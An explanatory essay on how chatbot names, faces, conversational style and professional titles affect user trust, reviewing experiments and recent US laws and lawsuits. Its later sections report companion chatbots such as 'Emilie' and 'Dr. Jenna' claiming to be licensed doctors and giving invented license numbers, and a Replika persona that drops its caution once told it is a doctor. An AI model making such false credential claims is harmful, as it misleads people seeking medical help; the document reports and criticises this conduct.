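*The Mind in the Machine* (2014) reports the most often cited experiment on how a name affects trust. Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, and another had a car that could control its own steering and speed. A third group had the same self-driving car, but the researchers called it Iris, referred to it as female, and gave it a recorded human voice. The voice followed nearly the same script that an experimenter read aloud to the group with the unnamed self-driving car.

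After a first drive, participants filled in a questionnaire about how much they trusted the car. During a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash designed to be unavoidable. The researchers measured each driver's heart rate and had students rate from video how startled the driver looked.

Drivers with Iris stayed calmer than drivers with the unnamed self-driving car (d = 0.68, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations). They also blamed the car and its makers less for the crash. But the two groups' questionnaire answers did not differ significantly. The widely quoted result that people trusted Iris more comes from a score that combined the questionnaire with the physical reactions (d = 0.48).

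This experiment is limited evidence that a human name increases trust, because the name, gender and voice all changed together. A voice that tells the driver what is about to happen could be calming under any name. Drivers can also be calm without letting the car do more of the driving, so the experiment provides little evidence about reliance.

Waytz and colleagues proposed that drivers trusted Iris more because it seemed to have more of a mind. They reasoned that people trust a thoughtful doctor more than a thoughtless one, so a car that seems able to think should also seem better at driving. Drivers did attribute more of a mind to Iris, and this statistically accounted for part of the difference in trust. But the questions about the car's mind included how smart it was and how well it could plan a route. Someone who thinks a car plans routes well already has some confidence in its abilities,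 so the explanation comes close to restating the result.

The two theories predict different reactions to Ana, the hypothetical health chatbot. If people apply social rules automatically, a user may hesitate to contradict Ana even while knowing that she is software. If trust depends on users attributing a mind to the chatbot, the name should increase trust only when it makes them think that Ana understands them.

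### When a human face puts people off

Human-like cues can also reduce trust. A person who sees a human face may expect human abilities and be disappointed when the system misunderstands a simple question. The face itself can be unpleasant too. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human and people find them eerie. He called the sharp drop in liking at that point the uncanny valley, and proposed that liking recovers only when the likeness is nearly perfect.

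Mori's graph was hypothetical, and later evidence for it is mixed. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that measured trust and either the uncanny valley or something related to it. Many reported that eeriness reduced trust, while others found no significant effect. Most used still images or hypothetical situations, and most measured trust by questionnaire.

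Some studies never produced an uncanny valley, so they couldn't show how it affects trust. Alipour and colleagues describe one strict standard under which a test needs at least five levels of human-likeness, rated by independent judges, and a direct measure of eeriness. The dip must then appear in the more human half of the range. Comparing one cartoon with one photograph can't show this curve. Showing that people dislike a particular face isn't enough either, because they may dislike it for looking sick or dead.

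The uncanny valley is probably a minor problem for most chatbots, because neither a small photograph of a real person nor a simple drawing looks almost but not quite human. The risk is greater for realistic animated figures that speak, as the chatbot priest did, since their movements or voice may not match the face. One study that Reani and colleagues cite changed only a banking assistant's appearance, from machine-like to human-like, and found that people's sense of risk rose and fell in an uncanny-valley pattern instead of changing steadily.

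### David and bot#156

Reani and colleagues' experiment separates the effects of a name, a face and a style of conversation better than most. They named their simulated financial adviser either "bot#156" or "David" and gave it either a picture of a computer or a photograph of a man. They also varied whether it wrote in a human-like style, which included friendly small talk and a pause with "thinking" dots. The researchers tested all eight combinations, and participants rated the adviser after it recommended an investment.

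The photograph made the adviser seem 0.20 points more human on a seven-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The human-like style had a larger effect, and the name made no difference. Even the adviser with all three human cues scored only about 0.57 points higher than the one with none.

None of the cues, alone or in combination, significantly changed cognitive trust (confidence in the adviser's competence) or affective trust (the feeling that it is warm and means well). But participants who saw the adviser as more human also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

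Reani and colleagues take this to mean that the cues build trust indirectly, by making the adviser seem more human. But the correlation could also arise because some people rate any chatbot generously on every question, or because people who already trust an adviser find it more human-like.

A rough calculation shows why the experiment can't decide between these accounts. The photograph raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.13 standard deviations. If the whole correlation with affective trust were causal, the photograph would raise affective trust by

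0.13 × 0.59 ≈ 0.08 standard deviations.

Comparing two halves of the 1,256 participants gives at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.16 standard deviations or larger. The photograph could therefore have had the proposed effect without the researchers detecting it. But an effect that small would hardly matter to a company choosing a portrait or a regulator considering a ban.

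The correlations suggest that novices might be more susceptible. Among participants who said they knew little about finance, those who found the adviser more human had more confidence in its competence, which in turn was linked to seeing less risk in its recommendation. This link was weaker among people who knew more. For them, seeing the adviser as more human was also linked to seeing *more* risk, separately from their confidence in its competence. These correlations don't show that a photograph would mislead a novice.

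### Why style counts for more than a name

Other studies also found that how a chatbot communicates matters more than its name. *To trust or not to trust a human(-like) AI* (Reuter, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports two conjoint studies, in which people judged descriptions of systems that combined a name, appearance, voice and communication style, so that researchers could estimate the weight of each feature. Voice and style significantly affected how human a system seemed, and voice affected how trustworthy it seemed slightly more than the other features did. For every feature, the more human-like versions seemed more trustworthy, a more favorable result for human-like design than Reani and colleagues found. However, comparing descriptions draws more attention to each feature than using a chatbot does.

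Users' own descriptions of chatbots support this. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries talked with GPT-4o about food and cooking, then described what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view, and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% brought up consciousness or a soul, although 75% had rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious on a questionnaire. This suggests that questionnaires can prompt opinions about a machine's mind that play little part in how people experience the conversation.

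This means a company that wants its chatbot to seem less human will achieve less by changing only its displayed name or picture than by changing how it talks. Renaming the chatbot from "David" to "bot#156" leaves its small talk in place, and removing the small talk usually requires changing the prompt.

### A trust game in six countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it is more human-like, with 2,400 participants from six countries. They varied two groups of features, design and sociability. The human-like design had a human emoji, a local name such as Alex, an informal tone, and replies that varied in speed and length. The machine-like design had features such as a robot emoji and quick, uniform replies. In the more sociable version, the chatbot was warm, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The chatbot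 never claimed to be human.

As intended, people rated the chatbot as more human-like when it had both groups of features than when it had neither, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. The design features alone added 0.21 points, and the sociability features alone added 0.18. The name was only one of the design features, so its separate effect is unknown.

To measure trust by behavior, the researchers used a trust game with real rewards, in which a player decides how much to hand over to a partner who may or may not return a share. People entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like chatbot as to the least human-like one (t = 0.038, p = 0.97). The comparison included nearly 1,200 people, so the test statistic narrows the likely effect to between −0.11 and +0.12 standard deviations.

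People wrote more to the human-like version, apparently because it wrote more to them, but they did not trust it more. A company could easily mistake these longer conversations for a sign of trust.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust did not change because people found the human-like chatbot no more competent or intelligent. That fits the theory of attributed mind in one respect, since a cue that does not make a machine seem more capable should not make people trust it more. But a chat about cooking gives people little reason to think about trust, and someone asking about a lump or a debt might respond quite differently to a friendly face.

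Krämer, Kühn and Horstmann (2025) also found no benefit. The subtitle of their paper, *My AI is not My (Virtual) Friend*, refers to cases in which human-like design cues "do not Foster Trust".

### An adviser called Alex

One recent experiment did find a large benefit from a name. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. They asked people in romantic relationships to imagine inheriting $10,000 and choosing between a safer and a riskier investment fund. An adviser then recommended the fund they had not chosen, and participants rated how likely they were to switch.

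In a study of 301 people, participants were more willing to follow advice from a romantic partner than from an automated adviser. In a second study, 298 people received advice from a partner, an unnamed automated adviser, or an automated adviser called Alex. They were more willing to follow Alex's advice than the unnamed adviser's, and about as willing to follow Alex's advice as their partner's. The main reason seemed to be affective trust, the feeling that the adviser cared about them.

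The finding that people trusted Alex as much as a romantic partner is imprecise. With about 100 people in each group, a difference of less than roughly 0.4 standard deviations would often have gone undetected, so Alex could have been noticeably less persuasive than a partner. Participants also had no money to lose, and how they imagined responding to a partner's advice may differ from what they would actually do.

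The name "Alex" probably succeeded where "David" had no effect because Hermann and Alberhasky's participants read only a short scenario, which gave few other facts about the adviser. Reani's participants had a conversation with theirs, and the way it wrote gave them better evidence than its name. The unnamed versions also differed. Even "bot#156" is a label for an individual, whereas "a robo-advisor" is a category of product, so the name Alex may have helped partly by making the adviser seem like someone in particular.

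If this explanation is right, a name should matter most before people have used a system, such as when they choose one in an app store, and less once it has answered a few questions. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Does a face make people follow the advice?

Most of these results concern the trust people report. The little evidence on how people act suggests that reported trust is easier to change than behavior. Alipour and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp, in which people solved tasks with advice from an agent that appeared as a computer, a virtual character or a human. People tended to report more trust when the agent looked more human. But its appearance didn't affect how much they actually trusted its advice during the task, which depended mainly on how good the advice was.

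A face may also affect one kind of trust but not others. Psychologists often divide trustworthiness into ability, integrity (being honest) and benevolence (being on your side). In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 270 Reddit users judged an AI assistant on a web page. Those who saw the assistant as more human also thought it more benevolent, but not reliably more able or honest, after accounting for how intelligent they thought it was. The study did not vary a name or face, so this is only a correlation, but it fits the finding that Alex gained mostly affective trust.

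Trust in an AI's benevolence may be no less dangerous than other kinds of trust. A user who believes that Ana means well may tell her more, or feel less need to look for a hidden motive when she recommends a product. Measuring whether people follow her medical advice would not detect either effect.

In health, the most recent evidence comes from Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*. They showed 536 people in China a video about sleep, presented by an avatar labeled as AI. One version had a more realistic avatar, more gestures and more personal language. This version made viewers feel more as if someone was there with them, but it had no significant direct effect on their trust in the health information. There was an indirect effect, in which viewers who felt this presence more strongly tended to find the presenter more credible,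 and those who found the presenter more credible tended to trust the information more.

The full package may have raised trust somewhat even though the study found no direct effect, because a "direct effect" in this kind of analysis is what remains after the researchers subtract the indirect route. But participants answered all the questions at the same time, so people who liked the information may have rated the presenter more highly because of it. The two videos also differed in length. Huo and colleagues measured only whether people intended to use the advice, so we don't know whether participants slept better or took melatonin more safely.

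### Why the results conflict

On average, people respond slightly more favorably to chatbots with a more human-like design. In *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025), Klein combined 800 results from 142 papers on text-based chatbots, with 41,642 participants. The average effect was g = 0.36, which, like d, is a difference in standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen user of the more human-like chatbot would respond more favorably than a randomly chosen user of the less human-like one about 60% of the time.

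That average is compatible with the null results on trust because it combines trust with liking, rapport, emotion and behavior, and human-like design may improve some of these more than others. It also combines different cues, so a friendly style can raise the average even if names have no effect. Reani and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that found a robust effect on trust, but in robots, which have a body and often a voice.

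The user's relationship to the machine also seems to matter. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) compared studies in which the AI was a servant with studies in which it was a collaborator, and found that human-like design affected trust more when the AI was a servant. The effect was also larger when people interacted with the AI remotely instead of on site. This may again depend on how much evidence people have for judging the AI, since someone working beside a machine can watch what it does.

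The evidence on culture is mixed. The meta-analysis *Bridging the trust gap* found that seeing a chatbot as human influenced trust more in Eastern cultures and less in more individualistic ones. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that Brazilians reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less when it had a human-like design without the warm conversation, a pattern that a simple division between East and West would not predict. Their analysis was exploratory and compared many outcomes across six countries, so some of the national differences may be due to chance, and the evidence is too weak to guide a company's choice of a chatbot's face for Japan.

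Trust also depends on how well the system works. If a human face raises expectations, people should lose more trust when the AI makes a mistake. But Mao and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that human-like design can help trust hold up when a system becomes less reliable, much as the drivers blamed Iris less for the crash. Which of these happens may depend on whether the mistake is one a person might make, since people forgive a person more easily for forgetting a date than for failing to understand a plain sentence.

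This leaves a gap in the evidence that matters for safety. In most of the recent experiments, the chatbot held one short conversation and had no obvious chance to make an error. If a face mainly affects how people respond to errors, these experiments would find little effect even if the face did harm later, when users go on trusting a chatbot that has already given them bad advice.

### Human words for AI in the news

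A company or journalist can also make an AI seem human without changing the product, by writing that it "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording affects readers. They edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

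The analysis covered 815 people in the United States. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans may lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers compared the results using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent. With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

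People's opinions could still change in one sitting. A separate group read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and afterward had a clearly more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. An article's content affected opinions much more than its use of human verbs did.

Hou and colleagues did not measure trust in a particular system, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Inie and colleagues that did, and it also found no overall effect of human-like wording. A study based on a single reading session can't rule out a slow effect from years of headlines. Still, the choice between "hallucinates" and "makes errors", which companies and critics argue over, probably has little immediate influence on the public.

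### Mascots

By 2026, several AI companies had adopted mascots, including OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Jolly, Microsoft's Mico and Anthropic's Clawd. A mascot can give software a personality without a human identity. The companies presumably hope that people will recognize and like the character, and like the product more as a result.

A mascot may be safer than a realistic human face. A simple cartoon doesn't look human enough to fall into the uncanny valley, and it is unlikely to make anyone think a person is answering. It might also raise expectations less, because few people expect professional judgment from a cartoon. But a charming character could still make the AI seem benevolent, and people may be less careful with something that seems harmless.

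The experiments on human-like design are only distantly comparable to giving an AI a mascot. Reani's machine-like adviser had a picture of a computer and Schimmelpfennig's had a robot emoji, and neither was a character designed to be lovable. On average, people trusted the advisers with these images no less than those with human images, so a company that replaces a human portrait with a mascot should not count on users becoming more cautious. To find out what a mascot does, a researcher would have to show people the same assistant with and without the mascot, and check both whether they like the assistant and whether they follow its wrong answers.

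If a company gives an AI a character's picture and also writes that character into the prompt, telling the model to be playful and affectionate, a researcher would have to test the picture and the new style separately.

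## Do professional titles and uniforms add authority, and do bans on them work?

A title such as "Dr." implies that the speaker is competent and that a licensing authority has confirmed it, which an ordinary name or a mascot does not. In the United States, falsely claiming to be a doctor can lead to prosecution, and some states have now extended that rule to chatbots. These laws rest on the assumption that a title gives a chatbot authority it has not earned. Research on competence labels suggests that this is true before people use a system, but that the effect can reverse afterward.

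### The toddler and the trained professional

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) described an AI agent in different ways, likening it to a toddler, a shrewd executive or a trained professional, for example, but kept its performance the same. The descriptions differed in how competent and warm they made the agent sound. Many psychologists regard competence and warmth as the two main dimensions on which people judge one another.

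In the main experiment, 260 people read a description and then planned a vacation with the agent. They had to compare trips from Montreal to New York, Berlin and Paris and choose one that met a list of requirements. A hidden person who did not know which description the participant had read typed the agent's replies, so every version performed at a human level.

Assimilation theory predicts that an impressive description will improve people's opinion of the agent, because people see what they expect to see. Contrast theory predicts that the same description will leave them disappointed, because they notice the gap between what they expected and what they got.

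The results for competence fitted contrast theory. People found the agent more usable, and were more willing to adopt and cooperate with it, when its description had suggested low competence. In a second study with more descriptions, people's intention to adopt the agent fell rapidly as the described competence rose. But people who expected a warm agent liked it more and talked with it longer.

But in a third study, people preferred to try systems described as more competent and warmer. A grand title may therefore attract users and then disappoint them. If the same holds for Ana, the hypothetical health chatbot, fewer people would try her without the "Dr.", but those who did might be more willing to cooperate with her, including when her medical advice is bad.

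Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people will think less of an agent that projects high competence, no matter how good it really is. Their experiment can't show this, because the agent was equally good in every condition. They also measured what people thought of the agent, not whether they followed wrong advice.

The vacation task may also have made disappointment unusually likely. Travelers can see at once that a suggested trip leaves on the wrong date, but patients may not learn for weeks, if ever, that a diagnosis was wrong. In the meantime, they might keep judging the advice by the title. "Dr." could therefore add more authority in medicine than "trained professional" did in travel planning, though this is only a guess.

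A humbler role can also be more useful. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier research on teaching software, which found that learners gained more confidence in their own abilities from agents presented as motivators or mentors than from agents presented as experts. A chatbot that helps people stop smoking might work better if presented as a coach than as a doctor.

These descriptions were all in words, and a uniform could work differently because it stays in view throughout the conversation. The chatbot priest is weak evidence about uniforms because the collar came with a title and a voice, so the case doesn't show whether a white coat alone would make a patient more likely to follow a chatbot's advice.

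### What a license adds

A license gives people a reason to trust a doctor whose advice they can't judge for themselves, because a licensed doctor has met the state's requirements and a medical board can discipline serious misconduct. A chatbot that invents a license number falsely claims to have met those requirements and to be accountable to a board.

A professional title can also mislead people about accuracy. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026), the physician Jennifer Kraschnewski describes a study she co-authored in which common language models diagnosed cases correctly about 76% of the time. She said their error rate was more than double an average physician's. On those figures, a user who trusted the model like a physician would expect fewer than 12 wrong diagnoses in 100 cases and get about 24.

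### California's law on titles

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), known as AB 489, took effect on January 1, 2026. It extends California's existing restrictions on professional titles rather than listing forbidden words of its own. Those restrictions make it a crime for unlicensed people to use words or letters implying that they may practice a health profession. For physicians, the restricted terms include "doctor", "physician", "Dr." and "M.D."

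AB 489 lets the state enforce these restrictions against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such a term in its "advertising or functionality". It also bars any term, letter or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the AI's advice, care, reports or assessments. Each use is a separate violation.

The word "functionality" matters if a company changes only what appears on the screen. If the company removes "Dr." from Ana's header but leaves it in her prompt, it could commit a violation each time she introduces herself as a doctor. Even after rewriting the prompt, the company would have to test the result. If the new Ana claimed to be a doctor in one conversation in 1,000, a million conversations would contain at least 1,000 violations.

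The law covers both developers and deployers, so a clinic that offered the chatbot on its website could be liable as well as the company that built it. The wording might also cover the developer of the underlying model when someone else wrote the title into the prompt, but this is less clear.

Each profession's licensing board enforces the law and can ask a court for an injunction or restraining order. The California Board of Psychology's *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*, an advisory on the new law, lists cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline as further options. Discipline is a serious threat to psychologists because they could lose their licenses, but most software companies don't hold one.

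One gap in AB 489 is clothing. The law covers terms, letters and phrases, and a photograph of a woman in a white coat contains none of these unless the coat has "M.D." on it. The Board of Psychology interprets the law more broadly, to include clinical terminology and "other representations" that could mislead a consumer, but a court might not accept that interpretation for a picture alone.

The second gap is medical advice from a chatbot that doesn't claim to be a doctor. AB 489 bars false claims about who is giving the advice, so it would not obviously apply to a chatbot that says "I'm an AI, and you have pneumonia," even though diagnosis is normally a doctor's job. Other laws on practicing medicine might apply.

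There is little evidence on whether AB 489 has reduced false claims. In April 2026, the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed a later bill. Its analysis, *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), described serious concerns that platforms were deploying chatbots that claimed to be licensed doctors and psychologists, and said concerns remained "despite recent legislation". But AB 489 had been in force for less than four months, and continuing concern does not show whether false claims had become rarer.

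### Emilie

Pennsylvania can pursue such claims without a special AI law. On May 1, 2026, its State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under the state's ordinary Medical Practice Act. More than 20 million people a month use Character.AI to talk with characters, most of them made by other users.

Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI began when a state investigator opened an account, searched for "psychiatry" and found a large number of characters (Levy, 2026, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*). The profile of one of them, Emilie, read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient" (NPR, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor*).

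The investigator told Emilie about feeling sad and empty. The complaint alleges that Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether the investigator wanted to book an assessment. When the investigator asked if Emilie could assess whether medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It said it had studied medicine at Imperial College London and held licenses in the United Kingdom and Pennsylvania, and it gave a false Pennsylvania license number.

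Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April, according to the law firm Cooley. This shows that the character was popular, but not how many people asked it about their health or believed it was a doctor.

According to Cooley, Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act bars unlicensed people from practicing medicine, purporting to practice it, or presenting themselves as authorized to do so, whether by a title or in any other way. The state may therefore need to show only that the chatbot used a false title or license number, not that it treated anyone or that anyone believed it.

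Character Technologies responds that its characters are fictional and that users create them for entertainment and roleplay. Every chat includes a disclaimer that the character isn't a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. Another disclaimer warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues in part that a user who knows the conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

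The argument has some force, because "You are her patient" reads like the opening of a scene, and a person who wants to act out a psychiatric drama has not been deceived. But the argument is about whether users relied on the claim, whereas the Medical Practice Act is about what somebody claimed to be. Cooley warns that a company's disclaimers may count against it as evidence that it knew the law.

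The disclaimer also has the same weakness as a display-only change, because it appears on the screen while the character goes on claiming to be a doctor, so users receive two contradictory messages. The disclaimer is the same in every chat, but the character gives its license number in answer to a question the user has just asked. Kraschnewski told White that she isn't convinced such disclaimers get through to people. New York's Senate voted in May 2026 for a bill, S7263A, that would stop chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users they were talking to a machine. Violations would cost up to $15,000 a day.

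The Pennsylvania case became more complicated on October 12, when Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. In a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company cited high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and its dealings with regulators. It had more than $50 million in debt and planned to auction its assets, with a baseline bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

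Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court what they would want from any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that their requests include removing characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or attorneys. The states had tried to negotiate terms with the company before it filed for bankruptcy but reached no agreement. Their notice mentions the Pennsylvania suit but is not a lawsuit or an objection to a sale.

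No ruling in the Pennsylvania case appears to have been published. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, with an exception for governments enforcing health and safety rules, so the state may be able to continue. If the company sells the platform first, the court may not decide whether a disclaimer excuses a false license.

### False license numbers on other sites

Spotlight PA, a nonprofit newsroom, repeated the state's test of Character.AI on other popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or wrote a description to create one, listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. White reports that bots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) gave false Pennsylvania license numbers when the reporter asked.

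"Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie with more than 37,000 "connectors", suggested that symptoms described to it could come from depression and said it had practiced medicine for five years. Its license number was "12345".

The test of Replika was close to an experiment. When the reporter first asked whether the character was a doctor, it said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. After the reporter told it that it was a doctor, the same character gave a false license number. So telling a model that it is a doctor can be enough to remove its caution, as we would expect from the results on professional personas.

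Kindroid, one of the five companies, gave White a similar explanation for the numbers. It said that a model playing a physician produces "plausible-sounding output that matches the role", just as it would invent a patient's history, and that it can't look anything up in the state's registry. This is a reasonable explanation but a poor defense, because a company that can predict a false answer can also try to prevent it. Under the same conditions, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

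White's article describes a small test in which the reporter chose or created doctor personas and then asked for their credentials, which made a false answer more likely. The test doesn't show how often ordinary users receive a false license number. But asking about credentials is natural, and a cautious patient would be more likely to do it than a careless one.

The suit against Character.AI may have had some effect on other companies. Replika told White (2026, *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*) that it had "taken measures" to address valid concerns raised by the case, but did not say what they were. White also reports that Pennsylvania has a task force looking for more chatbots that pose as professionals, and that officials have suggested more suits could follow.

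### Rules on the service itself

Some states regulate what a chatbot does as well as what it calls itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Delaware's new law forbids any "nonhuman entity" from practicing medicine or using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse".

California's legislature tried to follow AB 489 with SB 903, a bill regulating the use of AI in psychotherapy services. It passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). According to an August summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the bill would have let psychotherapy providers use AI for administrative and supplementary support. They could not have let it talk with clients as a therapist, detect their emotional states or produce a diagnosis or treatment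 plan unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. The bill would also have banned advertising psychotherapy through a companion chatbot.

The two California rules, AB 489 and the August version of SB 903, would treat some versions of a therapy chatbot very differently. The table applies both to four versions of Ana run by a therapy provider.

| Version of Ana | AB 489 | SB 903 |
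|---|---|---|
| "Dr. Ana, licensed psychologist", who conducts therapy alone | Barred | Barred |
| "Ana, an AI", who conducts therapy alone | Probably allowed | Barred |
| "Ana, an AI", whose assessments a therapist reviews and approves | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| "Dr. Ana, licensed psychologist", who only schedules appointments | Barred | Probably allowed |

The second version shows why supporters wanted SB 903. Joy Alafia, who directs the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, argued in a press release from Senator Padilla's office that technology can miss emotional cues, worsen psychotic episodes or give clients validation instead of real guidance. These problems would remain even if the technology were honestly labeled.

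Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. He objected that its restrictions were too broad, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). For example, a professional would have had to directly approve even routine screening results. Newsom invited legislators to keep working on the issue.

He also signed a narrower bill, AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. It requires health facilities to protect clinicians' independent judgment when software informs a patient's care, and it brings healthcare chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law. California now has some limits on the services AI can provide as well as on the titles it can use, though the limits on services are weaker than those SB 903 would have set for therapy.

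A rule on the service can still depend on how the service is presented. A therapy ban has to define therapy, and a company may try to avoid the ban by calling the same conversations coaching or wellness support. Federal law on medical devices is meant to prevent this. Cooley explains that the Food and Drug Administration decides what a product is for by looking at all the circumstances, including its design, its advertising and how people use it. If Ana still diagnoses diseases, renaming her a wellness assistant won't necessarily stop her from being a medical device. But most enforcement against chatbots so far has come from the states, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to look for ways to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

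After China introduced broader rules on human-like AI in July 2026, Alibaba and ByteDance withdrew persona chatbots. Withdrawing a chatbot ends its false claims but also removes whatever help or entertainment it provided. We can't tell from the withdrawals whether users became safer, because some may have moved to other chatbots.

Utah has taken a more permissive approach. Its agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health app, gives the company some regulatory flexibility in exchange for operating on agreed terms. This kind of agreement lets a state regulate how a service behaves without banning it, but only if the company agrees to take part.

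### Is presentation the right thing to regulate?

The main advantage of a rule on titles is that a state can enforce it easily. The Pennsylvania investigator needed only an account, a search and a few questions to find an alleged violation. To decide whether a chatbot gives bad therapy, clinicians would have to review many conversations against an agreed standard of good therapy, and they might still disagree.

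A ban on false credentials also takes little away from users, because the chatbot can still explain what a drug does or when a fever is dangerous without an invented license number. Banning the service itself can take away much more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) attributes the rise of AI tools for mental health partly to an overburdened care system. Some people who lose a therapy chatbot won't find a therapist. They may take the same problem to a general-purpose chatbot, which a rule on therapy providers might not cover.

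But a rule on titles doesn't change most of the advice, and the results for stroke patients suggest that deleting a title from the prompt could make some of it worse. If Khadpe's results carry over to medicine, people might also be more willing to cooperate with a chatbot that has a humbler label, in which case the rule would remove a lie without making users more skeptical of the advice.

Title rules are therefore easier to justify as a ban on deception than as a way to improve medical care. The case against deception is strong even without evidence of injury, for the same reason that a person may not pose as a doctor even if their advice is good. To justify the rules as improving care, legislators would need evidence that people act more safely once the title is removed, and neither the Pennsylvania suit nor the Spotlight PA test provides it.

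Fiction is the hardest case for such a rule, because a strict ban on the word "doctor" would also apply to a character in a hospital drama, but a general exception for fiction would allow Emilie. The rule could instead let a chatbot play a psychiatrist in a scene but require it to drop the role when a user steps outside the story by asking whether it is really licensed or describing their own symptoms. Companies probably could not achieve this with a single line in the prompt, since an instruction to answer honestly only partly worked on Diep's neurosurgeon persona.

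## Does a new name or look reduce harm to users?

A state can prove that a chatbot claimed to have a license without showing that anyone was harmed. Researchers have measured some outcomes closer to harm than trust ratings, including what people reveal to a chatbot, how they treat it and how they react when it changes. A new name or face has small effects on some of these outcomes, and not all of the effects are good for safety. The worst recorded reactions followed changes to a chatbot's personality while its name stayed the same.

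### Sam and Chatbot D12

A company can harm users by leaking their private information or using it to manipulate them. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues on whether the way a chatbot is introduced affects how much people reveal. Twenty-two adults each talked with two chatbots that followed the same script and asked about health, work, social life and personal goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named "Sam".

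People wrote longer answers to Sam than to D12, felt they had disclosed more to Sam, and found the conversation with Sam more comforting. They did not rate Sam as significantly more trustworthy, although an experiment with 22 people would usually miss a small difference. But they found D12 slightly friendlier and expressed stronger emotions to it.

Most participants suspected that both were chatbots, and Laban concludes that the framing works even when people know they are talking to a machine. But these participants only suspected it, and someone who thinks there is a one in three chance that a person is reading might write a fuller answer to be polite. The researchers also said that Sam was human, so they changed more than a name. Taking "Dr." off a chatbot that already calls itself an AI would probably have less effect.

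The length of a user's answer is also a poor measure of risk, because one word about a diagnosis can reveal more than a paragraph about a hobby. Telling a health chatbot more can even protect users, for example if they mention a medicine that makes the usual advice dangerous.

*Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* (Chen, Li and Ham, 2024) tested the effect of a chatbot's face separately from that of its conversational style. In the study, 248 people recruited through a Chinese survey platform watched a video of someone asking a chatbot about insomnia. They imagined being the user and rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they would be to share personal information.

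| Chatbot's picture | Human-like style | Mechanical style |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon person | 5.36 | 4.05 |
| Robot | 5.08 | 4.47 |

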